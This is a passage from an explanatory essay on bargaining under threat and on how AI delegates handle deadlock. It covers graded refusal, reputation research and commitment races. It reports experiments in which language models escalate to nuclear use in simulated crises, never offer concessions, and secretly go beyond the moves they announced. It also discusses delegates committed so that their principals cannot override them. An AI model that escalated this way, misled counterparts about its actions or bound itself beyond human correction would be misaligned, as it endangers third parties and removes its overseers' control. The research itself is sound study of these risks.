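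The result also depends on a challenger knowing exactly how much the other side will concede. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that one-sided challenges would be riskier if the challenger had to guess. The basic game is also played only once, whereas in a version with two rounds, a player that loses territory in the first has more to gain from a challenge in the second. In their numerical example, this stops two patient players from making any claims in the first round, while short-sighted players would each make one 20% of the time. Patience may not restrain a strong state with a very small share, or one that would become stronger by expanding.

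A state can make itself a less attractive target by reducing what it would lose in a war, for instance with missile defences, because it will then concede less. Baliga and Sjöström note that it could also hand the decision to somebody less averse to conflict. A state with an AI delegate could do this with one line in a prompt. But suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war over the strait, and both states send delegates that act as if the loss would be 50. Each delegate makes a claim a third of the time, war follows 11% of the time, and the average loss to each state is 111 instead of about 2.

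### Greedy and frightened opponents

Whether yielding invites threats also depends on why the other side is making them. Jervis's deterrence model fits an opponent that wants more than it has and is looking for weakness. If the rival across the strait wants the whole strait, conceding 10% will encourage it to ask for another 10%. His spiral model fits an opponent that mainly fears for what it already holds. If the rival fears losing its half, an extra warship will make it send two of its own. Both kinds of rival send warships, so a government may not be able to tell from their behaviour which one it faces.

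A government that guesses wrong makes its situation worse. According to course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, war results from misperception in both the deterrence model and the spiral model, because a government wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. People who favour deterrence usually cite the 1930s, when Germany met concessions with larger demands, while those who worry about spirals cite July 1914.

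The two patterns can also overlap. According to other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, appeasement can breed contempt. A state that thinks its neighbour is a coward may start bullying it, and the two can enter a spiral. Such a spiral tends to be slower, because the bully knows it is doing harm and a firm reply shows that it misjudged the neighbour.

A government also cannot easily reassure a rival and press it for concessions at the same time. Yoder (2026) contrasts these aims in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A state that wants to reassure tries to show that its goals are compatible with the other side's, while one that wants concessions has a reason to exaggerate.

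Baliga and Sjöström's model partly explains when each diagnosis applies. When war would do little harm and moving first is a large advantage, each side makes claims because it fears that the other will, so reassurance helps. If war would do great harm, each side instead makes claims because it expects the other to back down, so looking weak is dangerous. If the model is right, the objection to yielding is most relevant when deadlock would do the most harm.

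That conclusion holds for players who fear losing ground but may fail for those who fear a surprise attack. Baliga and Sjöström say that such players could fear each other even when conflict would be very damaging. In a later article on war and misperception, Jervis describes how this might happen even when governments know a war would be ruinous. They may see a very dangerous policy as safe. Late in a deep conflict, they may also decide that war is inevitable and that striking first is the only way to limit the damage. A threat that had deterred the opponent a week earlier could then provoke an attack.

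### Does backing down damage a state's reputation?

The objection that yielding invites more threats assumes that opponents remember who yielded. Several political scientists have searched the archives for leaders who judged an opponent by its past retreats, and found very few. Yet leaders act as if their opponents will remember. President Truman justified fighting in Korea by saying that a failure to respond would invite aggression elsewhere.

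*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises this sceptical work before challenging it. Jonathan Mercer used psychology to argue that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to the circumstances of the crisis and therefore don't expect another one. Daryl Press studied German decisions in the 1930s and American decisions in the Cold War, and found no evidence that either government predicted its opponents' behaviour from their record of backing down. Both concluded that leaders judge an opponent by its present power and interests.

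Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that the sceptics looked for evidence in the wrong place. A past retreat shapes what other governments believe about a state's interests, and they can later act on that belief without mentioning the retreat. The retreat also matters most before a crisis, when a government is choosing whom to challenge. In 1982, Argentina's foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colonial issue, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Records from after the invasion contain no direct sign of this reasoning.

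To test the idea, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to war. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and checked whether other states started disputes with it afterwards. They also accounted for its power, alliances, neighbours and number of recent disputes.

A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Challenges from states other than the one it had yielded to were still about 60% more likely, so onlookers seem to learn from a retreat too. A change of leader made no clear difference, but the type of dispute did. A state that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over something else had a far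 smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

These are correlations, and a state may both back down and attract challenges because of some weakness that the data do not capture. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, objects that the study does not measure reputation. It records what states did and what happened to them, but not what anyone believed. In the online magazine War on the Rocks, Pfundstein Chamberlain disputes a narrower claim, that the United States must carry out every threat today if its threats are to work tomorrow, and argues that the record of American threats does not support it. Both sides could be right, since a retreat might attract some challenges without making every later threat worthless.

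*Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?* (Myrick and Wang, 2026) examined these beliefs directly through a survey experiment in China in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Participants who read about a weak American response thought the United States less resolute, but their attitudes towards Taiwan did not change. This fits the finding that a retreat does the most damage in similar disputes. However, the experiment measured public opinion, and the Chinese leadership might reason differently.

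Standing firm can also fail to protect a state's reputation for resolve. Joshua Schwartz's dissertation, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), argues that fighting to demonstrate resolve can backfire because a war may leave the public so weary that others expect the government to avoid the next one. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that had recently fought and won faced fewer challenges.

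Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) write in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* that specialists have moved some way towards agreeing that reputation matters. A government deciding whether to yield also needs to know how much it matters. Suppose a state normally faces one new challenge every ten years. If backing down doubles the chance in the following year, and the increase fades evenly over a decade, the state will face about 0.55 extra challenges. If standing firm would have carried a 5% risk of war, backing down leads to less risk overall unless each extra challenge carries a risk above about 9%. This comparison leaves out the value of whatever the state gave up, but it shows that damage to reputation is one harm to weigh against others and won't automatically outweigh an immediate danger.

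### How often must a party refuse?

A party can give in to threats some of the time, since always giving in rewards threats and never giving in will sometimes lead to the threatened disaster. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Kokotajlo with an example from the ultimatum game, in which two players have $10 to divide. Yudkowsky considers $5 each to be fair. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for the fair share.

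Such a policy is a graded refusal: it rejects an excessive demand just often enough that making it does not pay. In Yudkowsky's example, a deadlock leaves both players with nothing. To see what happens when it is worse than that, let *L* be the demander's own deadlock cost and *r* the probability of refusal. A demand for 6 of the 10 units then brings the demander, on average,

6(1 − *r*) − *rL* = 6 − *r*(6 + *L*)

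The demand stops paying when this is no more than 5, which requires

*r* ≥ (6 − 5) / (6 + *L*)

This is the demander's break-even risk, expressed as the share of demands the refuser must turn down. That share is one in six if *L* is zero but only one in 1,006 if *L* is 1,000, because even a very small chance of losing 1,000 cancels out a gain of 1.

Refusing also hurts the refuser, who gives up the 4 units on offer and suffers a deadlock cost that may differ from the demander's. The last column shows the refuser's average loss compared with always accepting the 4 units.

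| Demander's deadlock cost | Refuser's deadlock cost | Refusal rate needed | Refuser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 16 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,006 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 6 | 167 |

Yielding more as the stakes rise does not have to reward threats. When a deadlock would hurt both sides equally, the refuser can refuse less and less often and still leave the demander with nothing to gain. In that case, the refuser's average loss never exceeds 1 unit, however bad the deadlock would be.

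But the safe refusal rate depends on the demander's deadlock cost, so a party that considers only its own cost will get the rate wrong. If a deadlock would cost the refuser 1,000 and the demander nothing, and the refuser turns down only one demand in 1,006, the demander averages 5.99 units and has an incentive to keep making demands. To remove that incentive, the refuser must still refuse one time in six, at an average loss of 167. The hospital with the encrypted records is close to this position, since the criminals lose little if it doesn't pay.

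A larger demand has to be refused more often. The required refusal rate for a demand of *d* units is (*d* − 5)/(*d* + *L*). For a demand of 9, that is 44% when *L* is zero and about 0.4% when *L* is 1,000.

Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applies the same idea to a game of chicken in which a crash costs each side 100, the winner gets 5, and the loser gets −1. Samin takes 2 each as the fair result, which is what the players would average if they tossed a coin to decide the winner. Against an opponent committed to not yielding, Samin would yield 97% of the time, so the opponent would average 1.85, less than the fair 2. Samin's policy loses about 4 on average against such an opponent, compared with 100 for a player who never yields.

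People already bargain in roughly this way. *Ultimatum Game*, a summary of the research, reports that responders almost always accept half and are more likely to reject an offer the lower it is. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused an offer of 30%. If responders refuse that offer 29% of the time, a proposer does no better on average than by offering half, and the farmers refused more often than that.

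In an ordinary ultimatum game, a larger sum multiplies every payoff by the same factor, so the refusal rate needed to deter a given split stays the same. But people seem to refuse less often as the sum grows. The Indian villagers in Andersen and colleagues' experiment did, and proposers took advantage by offering smaller shares, which is consistent with the objection, though proposers in the Indonesian experiment hardly did so.

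### When graded refusal fails

Graded refusal deters only an opponent that works out what its demand is worth and changes it accordingly. If the opponent is too angry to calculate, or locked in its demand long ago, refusing just adds to the damage. When both sides would lose 1,000, a party that refuses at the required rate ends up with 5 units if the opponent is deterred and about 3 if it isn't, so refusing beats always accepting 4 when deterrence works more than half the time. If only the refuser would lose 1,000, deterrence has to work more than 99.4% of the time.

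Even these figures assume that a party that always accepts faces a demand for only 6. An opponent sure of acceptance would ask for nearly all 10, so the comparison understates the case for graded refusal. If an opponent's demands don't depend on how its targets respond, though, a party has no reason to refuse them. A driver who swerves around a boulder in the road, a case Samin discusses, does not encourage more boulders.

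The opponent must also believe the odds of refusal. A delegate that refuses one demand in 1,006 has about a 90% chance of accepting 100 demands in a row, which would make its record identical to that of a delegate that always gives in. The opponent would therefore have to inspect the delegate's instructions, trust a published policy, or study how the underlying model behaves. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that language models vary in how they play the ultimatum game, but that their choices are predictable once the stakes and the type of opponent are known. An opponent could use such predictions to find a delegate that never refuses.

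The odds are even harder to believe because refusing makes no sense when the time comes to do it. A party that has just drawn the unlucky number must accept a loss of 1,000 rather than settle for 4, and a human negotiator would be tempted to draw again. Schelling's brinkmanship avoids this problem by leaving the disaster to events that nobody controls. A delegate could leave the decision to a random number, but only if its principal cannot step in at the last minute.

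Misjudging how much the other side would lose in a deadlock does fairly little harm as long as both sides share the danger. If the refuser thinks the demander would lose 1,000 units in a deadlock, but the real loss would be 500, it refuses too rarely, and the demander still gains about half a unit by asking for 6. The refuser can guard against this by doubling its refusal rate, but that raises its own average loss from 1 unit to 2.

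All these averages leave out harm to outsiders. If a deadlock would also cause outsiders to lose 100,000 units, a refusal rate of one in 1,006 would impose an average loss of about 99 units on them each time, to protect a single unit. A delegate that counted that harm would usually accept the 4 units, and an opponent could exploit this if it knew.

Finally, the two sides have to agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist and punish bullying, but define a fair share by different formulas from bargaining theory. Each mistakes the other's reasonable request for an attack, and they end up in all-out war. Graded refusal makes such a disagreement much less dangerous. If one side sincerely believes that it deserves 6 and the other believes in an equal split, a deadlock in which each would lose 1,000 occurs about once in 1,000 disputes. But the disagreement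 persists, and after about 700 disputes they have a 50% chance of having had at least one deadlock. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that the example describes a property a solution should have, and that the general problem of competing commitments remains unsolved.

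## Do today's AI models bargain less rigidly when deadlock would be catastrophic?

An AI delegate can practise graded refusal only if its underlying model accounts for the harm deadlock would cause. Researchers have tested AI models in games of chicken and simulated nuclear crises, with mixed results. Most models yield when a crash is clearly the worst outcome, but some of the same models have used nuclear weapons in a simulation without ever making a concession.

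The most direct test would make deadlock more harmful and change nothing else. In the mixed equilibrium of the game of chicken, where deadlock means a crash, each side refuses to yield a tenth as often when the crash becomes ten times as bad. A model that adjusts to the danger should behave similarly. Most experiments also change something else, so their results are harder to interpret.

### When a crash is clearly the worst outcome

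*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for advice in 1,535 dilemmas, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. Of these, 379 were games of chicken. In one scenario that seems to be a game of chicken, two payment companies discover that someone has altered their shared ledger. Each would prefer that the other report the problem and take the blame, but if both stay quiet, both could face catastrophic penalties.

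Each model advised both sides separately and was not told that the other side's adviser was a copy of itself. Both sides cooperated in 77% of the chicken scenarios, compared with 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The main difference between the two games is that in chicken, the worst outcome is both sides refusing. Some models' advice changed far more. DeepSeek V3.2 had both sides cooperate in 8% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 93% of the chicken scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash in 18% and 95%.

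To see how much the stories mattered, Cobben and colleagues also showed 14 of the models only the payoffs. On average, these models reached the highest combined payoff in about 3% of the prisoner's dilemmas and about 79% of the chicken games. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 98% to zero in the prisoner's dilemma but rose from 92% to 94% in chicken. The stories therefore seem to account for most of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while the payoffs alone are enough to produce it in chicken.

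This is fairly good evidence that most of these models respond to whether a crash is worse than yielding. It is weak evidence of how they respond to a crash hundreds of times worse, because the payoffs behind the scenarios only ran from −10 to 10. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3 8B, a small model, were exceptions, with both sides yielding in only 40% and 27% of the chicken scenarios, respectively.

The most cautious models yielded more often than game theory would predict. With payoffs in that range, each side would hold at least 5% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both sides yielded in 97% of scenarios, so neither side held in more than 3%. Yielding this often is safe when two copies of the same model meet, but an opponent that knew to expect it would do best to hold every time.

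The models became much firmer when they expected the other side to yield. In a further experiment with six models, Cobben and colleagues told each side that the other had promised to swerve or signed a binding contract to do so. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with the promise and to 38% with the contract. Each assurance made sense by itself, but both sides received the same one and neither was true.

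Advice from a trusted mediator worked better, raising the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points across all six types of game in the benchmark, more than any other change did. The mediator privately recommended the cooperative choice to each side. Unlike a promise from the opponent, this recommendation gives a side no particular reason to go straight.

### What if only the crash gets worse?

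One study tested this directly. In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models played 38 games, including ordinary chicken and a high-stakes version with a worse payoff for a collision. The models saw the full history of earlier rounds and played against fixed strategies or one another.

The paper reports a single index of risk-taking for each model, with no separate rates for the two versions of chicken. The index, based on how often a model chose the risky option, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models, so most models rarely held firm in either version. If both versions count equally, a model with an index of 0.09 held firm in at most 18% of the rounds of ordinary chicken, even if it never did so in the high-stakes version. Most models therefore had little room to become more careful when a crash would be worse. Affonso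 has published the data for individual games, so other researchers can compare the two versions, though the nine leading models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

A model that avoids crashes may still ask for a lot. Affonso also had the models play a game in which two players each claim part of 100 tokens and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. Average claims ranged from 32% to 51%, while the same models' cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressive bargaining are separate traits. They may not be entirely separate, since Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, claimed less than OpenAI's newest. But a principal can't safely infer the size of a delegate's demands from its behavior in a prisoner's dilemma.

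Another way to raise the stakes is to multiply every payoff by the same number. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) did this in 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. In the basic version, each player's penalty is 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the cooperator gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

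In theory, multiplying the penalties should not change how the models play. At a factor of 1,000, mutual defection brings a penalty of 6,000, but cooperating with a defector brings 10,000, so defecting is still better whatever the other player does. All five models nevertheless changed how often they cooperated, often in opposite directions. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five oddly cooperated more when their instructions called them selfish than when they called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when called cooperative.

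These results are weaker evidence about chicken because mutual defection gets no worse relative to the other outcomes. Multiplying every payoff in a chicken game by 100 would also leave the ratio of the crash to the prize unchanged, so the mixed equilibrium would stay the same. A model that became more cautious would therefore be reacting to the size of the numbers, which a sensible bargainer would ignore if the payoffs include everything it cares about. The finding does suggest a practical risk that a delegate might behave differently depending on whether its principal states the possible losses in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

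Han and colleagues tested prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and the effect of the scale depended strongly on the language. Part of this may come from the translations, since the Chinese and Arabic versions described the outcomes as penalties but told the models to maximise a reward.

### Models in command of nuclear states

Simulated crises are closer to the strait dispute because the players can act many times and aren't given a table of payoffs. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced a move and privately chose its actual move, which could differ from the one announced. Occasionally, an "accident" replaced a side's move with a more aggressive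 one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 moves, which they saw only as descriptions in words. Payne gave each move a number for the analysis:

| Value | Move |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession |
| 0 | Return to the starting position |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing |
| 450 | Use of tactical nuclear weapons |
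| 850 | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike |
| 1,000 | Full strategic nuclear war |

The values show the order of the moves, so 900 is not twice as bad as 450.

Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. A player picking moves at random would have made about 170 concessions. The most accommodating move any model made was a return to the starting position, which was chosen 45 times (6.9% of all choices). The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never offered their opponents anything, even when they were losing.

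Threats seldom made the other side back off. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and this fell to 18% once a side had used nuclear weapons. The models' announcements were also a poor guide to their most dangerous moves. At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its moves.

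GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest move was 175, which is little more than nuclear posturing, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in one in six games. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Two of the deadline games ended in full nuclear war because the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's chosen moves of 950 and 725 to 1,000. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose full nuclear war, in one game. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for its survival, so the time limit may not be the only cause of the change.

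GPT-5.2's restraint did not help it win. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne argues that its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond in kind. Four losses are a small sample, but they fit the objection that a bargainer known for yielding will face more pressure.

### Did the models escalate because of their goals?

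*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports different results from games in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first game, the players set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

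League and Dawson conclude that a game's objectives may explain escalation better than the models' character. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. If those texts were enough to cause escalation, it should have appeared in the first two games as well. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out either explanation.

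They also write that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. In Payne's main results, however, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. Payne reports tactical use separately for each model, at 86% of games for Claude Sonnet 4, 79% for Gemini 3 Flash and 64% for GPT-5.2. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so these percentages amount to 32 cases of tactical use out of a possible 42. Since each game can include at most two cases, at least 16 of the 21 games (76%) must have involved tactical use. The true share could be as high as 95%, but the signalling figure does not establish that.

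The break-even risk, *g*/(*s* + *g* + *L*), shows why Red's instruction could have had such a large effect. A player told to resolve the dispute on its own terms may treat any compromise as a failure. If it considers compromise no better than deadlock, the value of settling, *s*, equals −*L*, and the break-even risk is 100%. The player should then accept any risk short of certain deadlock, even if deadlock would mean nuclear war.

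The instruction works much like the public promise in Dutta's model, which made a government refuse terms it would otherwise have accepted. A principal could cause the same problem unintentionally with an ordinary instruction such as "Get us 60% of the traffic," because a delegate that takes it literally has no reason to prefer 55% to a war.

A deadline can have the same effect. A player about to lose for good at the end of the next turn has little to gain from waiting. If the scenario describes that loss as the end of the regime, the player may consider it as bad as a nuclear war. GPT-5.2 may therefore have responded sensibly to its situation. Its choices show how it behaves when losing becomes worse, which is different from a test in which only war becomes worse.

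### Advice in a single nuclear crisis

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tests models on single decisions, without an opponent or a sequence of turns. Its creators, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, drawing partly on the International Crisis Behavior project. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a named nuclear-armed state. It can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

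Of the models tested, ERNIE 4.5 recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM-4.7 most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. Two of the five options were nuclear, so answers chosen at random would have been nuclear 40% of the time. Every model chose the nuclear options less often than that, but all of them sometimes recommended nuclear threats.

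Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences to some prompts, the first stating that the situation threatened the state's survival and the second mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Because the two sentences always appeared together, part of the effect may come from mentioning a strike. A threat to survival may also be a reason to stand firm, since it can make yielding as dangerous as fighting. The result shows that describing a crisis as graver won't reliably make models more cautious, but it doesn't show that they ignore the damage war would do.

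Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise the same. This might reflect real differences between states, or only what the models have read about North Korea.

A model's answer to the same prompt often changed between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four did on 67%. In one example, Llama 4 Maverick recommended a conventional threat four times and conventional force once, so a government that asked only once would have had a one-in-five chance of being advised to use force.

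This variation can't replace graded refusal, in which the negotiator sets the odds deliberately. Nobody chose how often Llama 4 Maverick would recommend an attack. An opponent would have trouble estimating those odds, and they might change if somebody reworded the prompt.

### Why can the same model yield in one test and escalate in another?

Differences between models cannot explain the whole contrast between the chicken games and the nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 had both sides yield in 97% of the chicken scenarios, but used tactical nuclear weapons in every simulation with a deadline. Gemini 3 Flash had both sides yield in 95% of the chicken scenarios and used tactical nuclear weapons in 79% of its simulated crises. The tests themselves differ in several ways:

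| Test | The model's role | Available moves | What the model knows about its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobben and colleagues | Adviser, one decision | Two | The story ranks all four outcomes |
| Payne | National leader, many turns | A ladder of 30 | The scenario sets out what the state could lose |
| League and Dawson | Leader of a state, several turns | Anything the player can describe | The players set their own aims, except Red in the last game |
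| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser, one decision | Five | The scenario describes a crisis without payoffs |

In a chicken scenario, the model is told that the worst result follows if neither side gives way, but in a crisis simulation it has to judge for itself how a nuclear war compares with losing territory. The simulation may also reward the more dangerous choice. Two of Payne's games ended on the last turn, when a nuclear strike gave one side a knockout victory. In a real war, the winner of such an exchange might have lost its own cities.

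Stating payoffs in numbers does not always make models more careful. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the share of good outcomes in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma fell by about 11 percentage points on average. The numbers may have led some models to treat a dangerous situation as a contest for points. Understanding how the outcomes rank is probably what matters in chicken, whether the model learns the ranking from a table or a clear description.

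A list of moves that includes nuclear strikes may lead players to think the game's designer expects somebody to use them. League and Dawson let their players describe any move in their own words, which may have helped them find a way out. But the list can't fully explain the players' behavior, because nobody used the eight concessions on Payne's ladder, and the players in League and Dawson's third game used nuclear weapons without choosing from a list. In the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, the mildest option is not to escalate, so a model that would have offered a concession could not do so.

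Role-play may explain some of the models' escalation. A model cast as an adviser can recommend caution in character, but one playing an embattled leader may write what such a leader would say in a novel or a history book. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini 3 Flash often said it was deliberately using that reputation. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that backing down would show every rival that pressure works, and then launched a large nuclear campaign. Many real leaders have made the same argument about reputation. But role-play is only a partial explanation, because the three models behaved very differently in similar roles. Gemini mentioned unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

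If a model escalates in a simulation because it is playing a part, the simulation may overstate the danger in real use. But a principal who tells the model in its prompt that it is a tough negotiator also gives it a part to play, so it could escalate in real use for the same reason.

The benchmark's percentages are also shares of individual answers, whereas the simulation's figures for tactical nuclear use are shares of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a side used nuclear weapons in only 1.9% of its turns, independently each time, it would use them at least once in about 26% of such games. With two such sides, at least one would use them in about 46% of games. A small risk of nuclear use in each decision can therefore add up to a large one over a long crisis, as in brinkmanship between states. But 46% is well below the 76% or more in the simulation, so the models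 must also have been more aggressive in individual turns.

Tests with only one decision also leave out the risk that a concession will invite further demands, so models may look more flexible in them than they would be in a real negotiation.

None of these experiments separates all these influences. League and Dawson changed the goal while leaving the players free to invent their moves, but they did not run the same crisis with a fixed list of moves. A better experiment would keep the models, roles and moves the same and vary how bad a war would be and how bad it would be to give way. A model would be responding to the stakes if it became firmer only when giving way became worse. If it stayed equally firm however bad a war would be, it would have the rigidity that makes the game of chicken dangerous.

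Results for one model may also not apply to its successors, and developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies. Affonso found that cooperation changed sharply between generations, falling from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rising from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. These figures come from cooperation games rather than chicken, but a principal that upgrades its delegate may still find that it negotiates quite differently under the same instructions.

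## How can AI delegates avoid being locked into incompatible demands?

A delegate can cause a deadlock just by following its instructions. Suppose the pump maker tells its delegate to pay no more than $90 per valve and ensures that nobody at the firm can change the limit before the deadline. The supplier then has to take the limit seriously, as with the human agents in Schelling's account of commitment.

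The limit is credible only to the extent that the principal cannot step in. If the firm keeps an emergency override, the supplier has a reason to wait for the firm to use it. A principal that wants to bargain hard therefore has a reason to give up the control that would let it correct a mistake. A mistake in the valve dispute might cost $10,000, but in the strait a delegate might take a false radar contact for an attack and open fire.

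Keeping an override does not guarantee that anybody will use it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to stop it, but they trusted the system.

### Are automated threats more convincing?

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the system found no working link to the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a bunker, who would make the final decision.

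In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether removing the person who makes the final decision makes a threat more effective. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone first read a vague warning. Half then read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

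People who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin's decision. They were also more reluctant to cross Russia's red line, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 11% of the other group. A second experiment with about 1,060 people left out the statements about who would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

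Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed 117 British Members of Parliament, whose views matter more in a real crisis. The MPs put the chance of a strike at about 39% with or without automation, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify backing down.

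Automation may therefore give a state some bargaining advantage, though the evidence from the MPs is mixed and all the choices were hypothetical. But people in the first experiment also thought an automated system about 13 percentage points more likely to launch by mistake. In the scenario, only Russia automates its threat. If NATO had also automated its defence of Estonia, neither side could have backed down in time.

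### How two delegates can commit at once

Human negotiators, such as two states or the writers of two binding letters, can lock themselves into incompatible demands if both commit. AI delegates may be able to make a wider range of commitments. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides their bargaining into two phases. In the first, each delegate can restrict how it will bargain later by committing to a complete procedure or to only part of one, such as never accepting less than half. The second begins once each delegate knows the complete procedure to which the other has committed. They then state their demands and what they will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, each carries out its fallback, which may be war.

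A delegate's procedure can depend on the other delegate's procedure. For example, a delegate might demand everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Two delegates that use this rule can settle on an even split. But if one of them meets a delegate that always demands 70%, they fight.

Before committing, a delegate also has to decide how much to learn about the other delegate. DiGiovanni notes that it may want to stop gathering information for a while. The other delegate may be considering a large demand because it expects the first to see the demand and give in, which won't work if the first isn't looking. But the other delegate may also stop looking, and then each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

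The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and if both commit during that delay, their demands add up to 120%.

Suppose each delegate commits at a random moment in the same 24 hours, and verification takes one hour. About 8% of the time, the second delegate will commit before it can verify the first's commitment. Cutting the delay to a minute would reduce this to about 0.1%. But each delegate has a reason to commit early, because the first to commit can get 60% and leave the other with 40%. This creates a commitment race, in which each side rushes to bind itself before the other does. If both commit within the same minute, they will still clash.

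An escape clause could keep delegates from being locked into incompatible demands, but a rival could exploit it. For example, each delegate could demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. A rival that knew about the clause could then make a large demand and wait for the delegate to back down. A delegate that expects this may keep its commitment unconditional.

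### Reducing the damage without changing the demands

Both delegates can keep their demands but agree in advance on a less destructive way to settle a clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022 as a "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have yielded.

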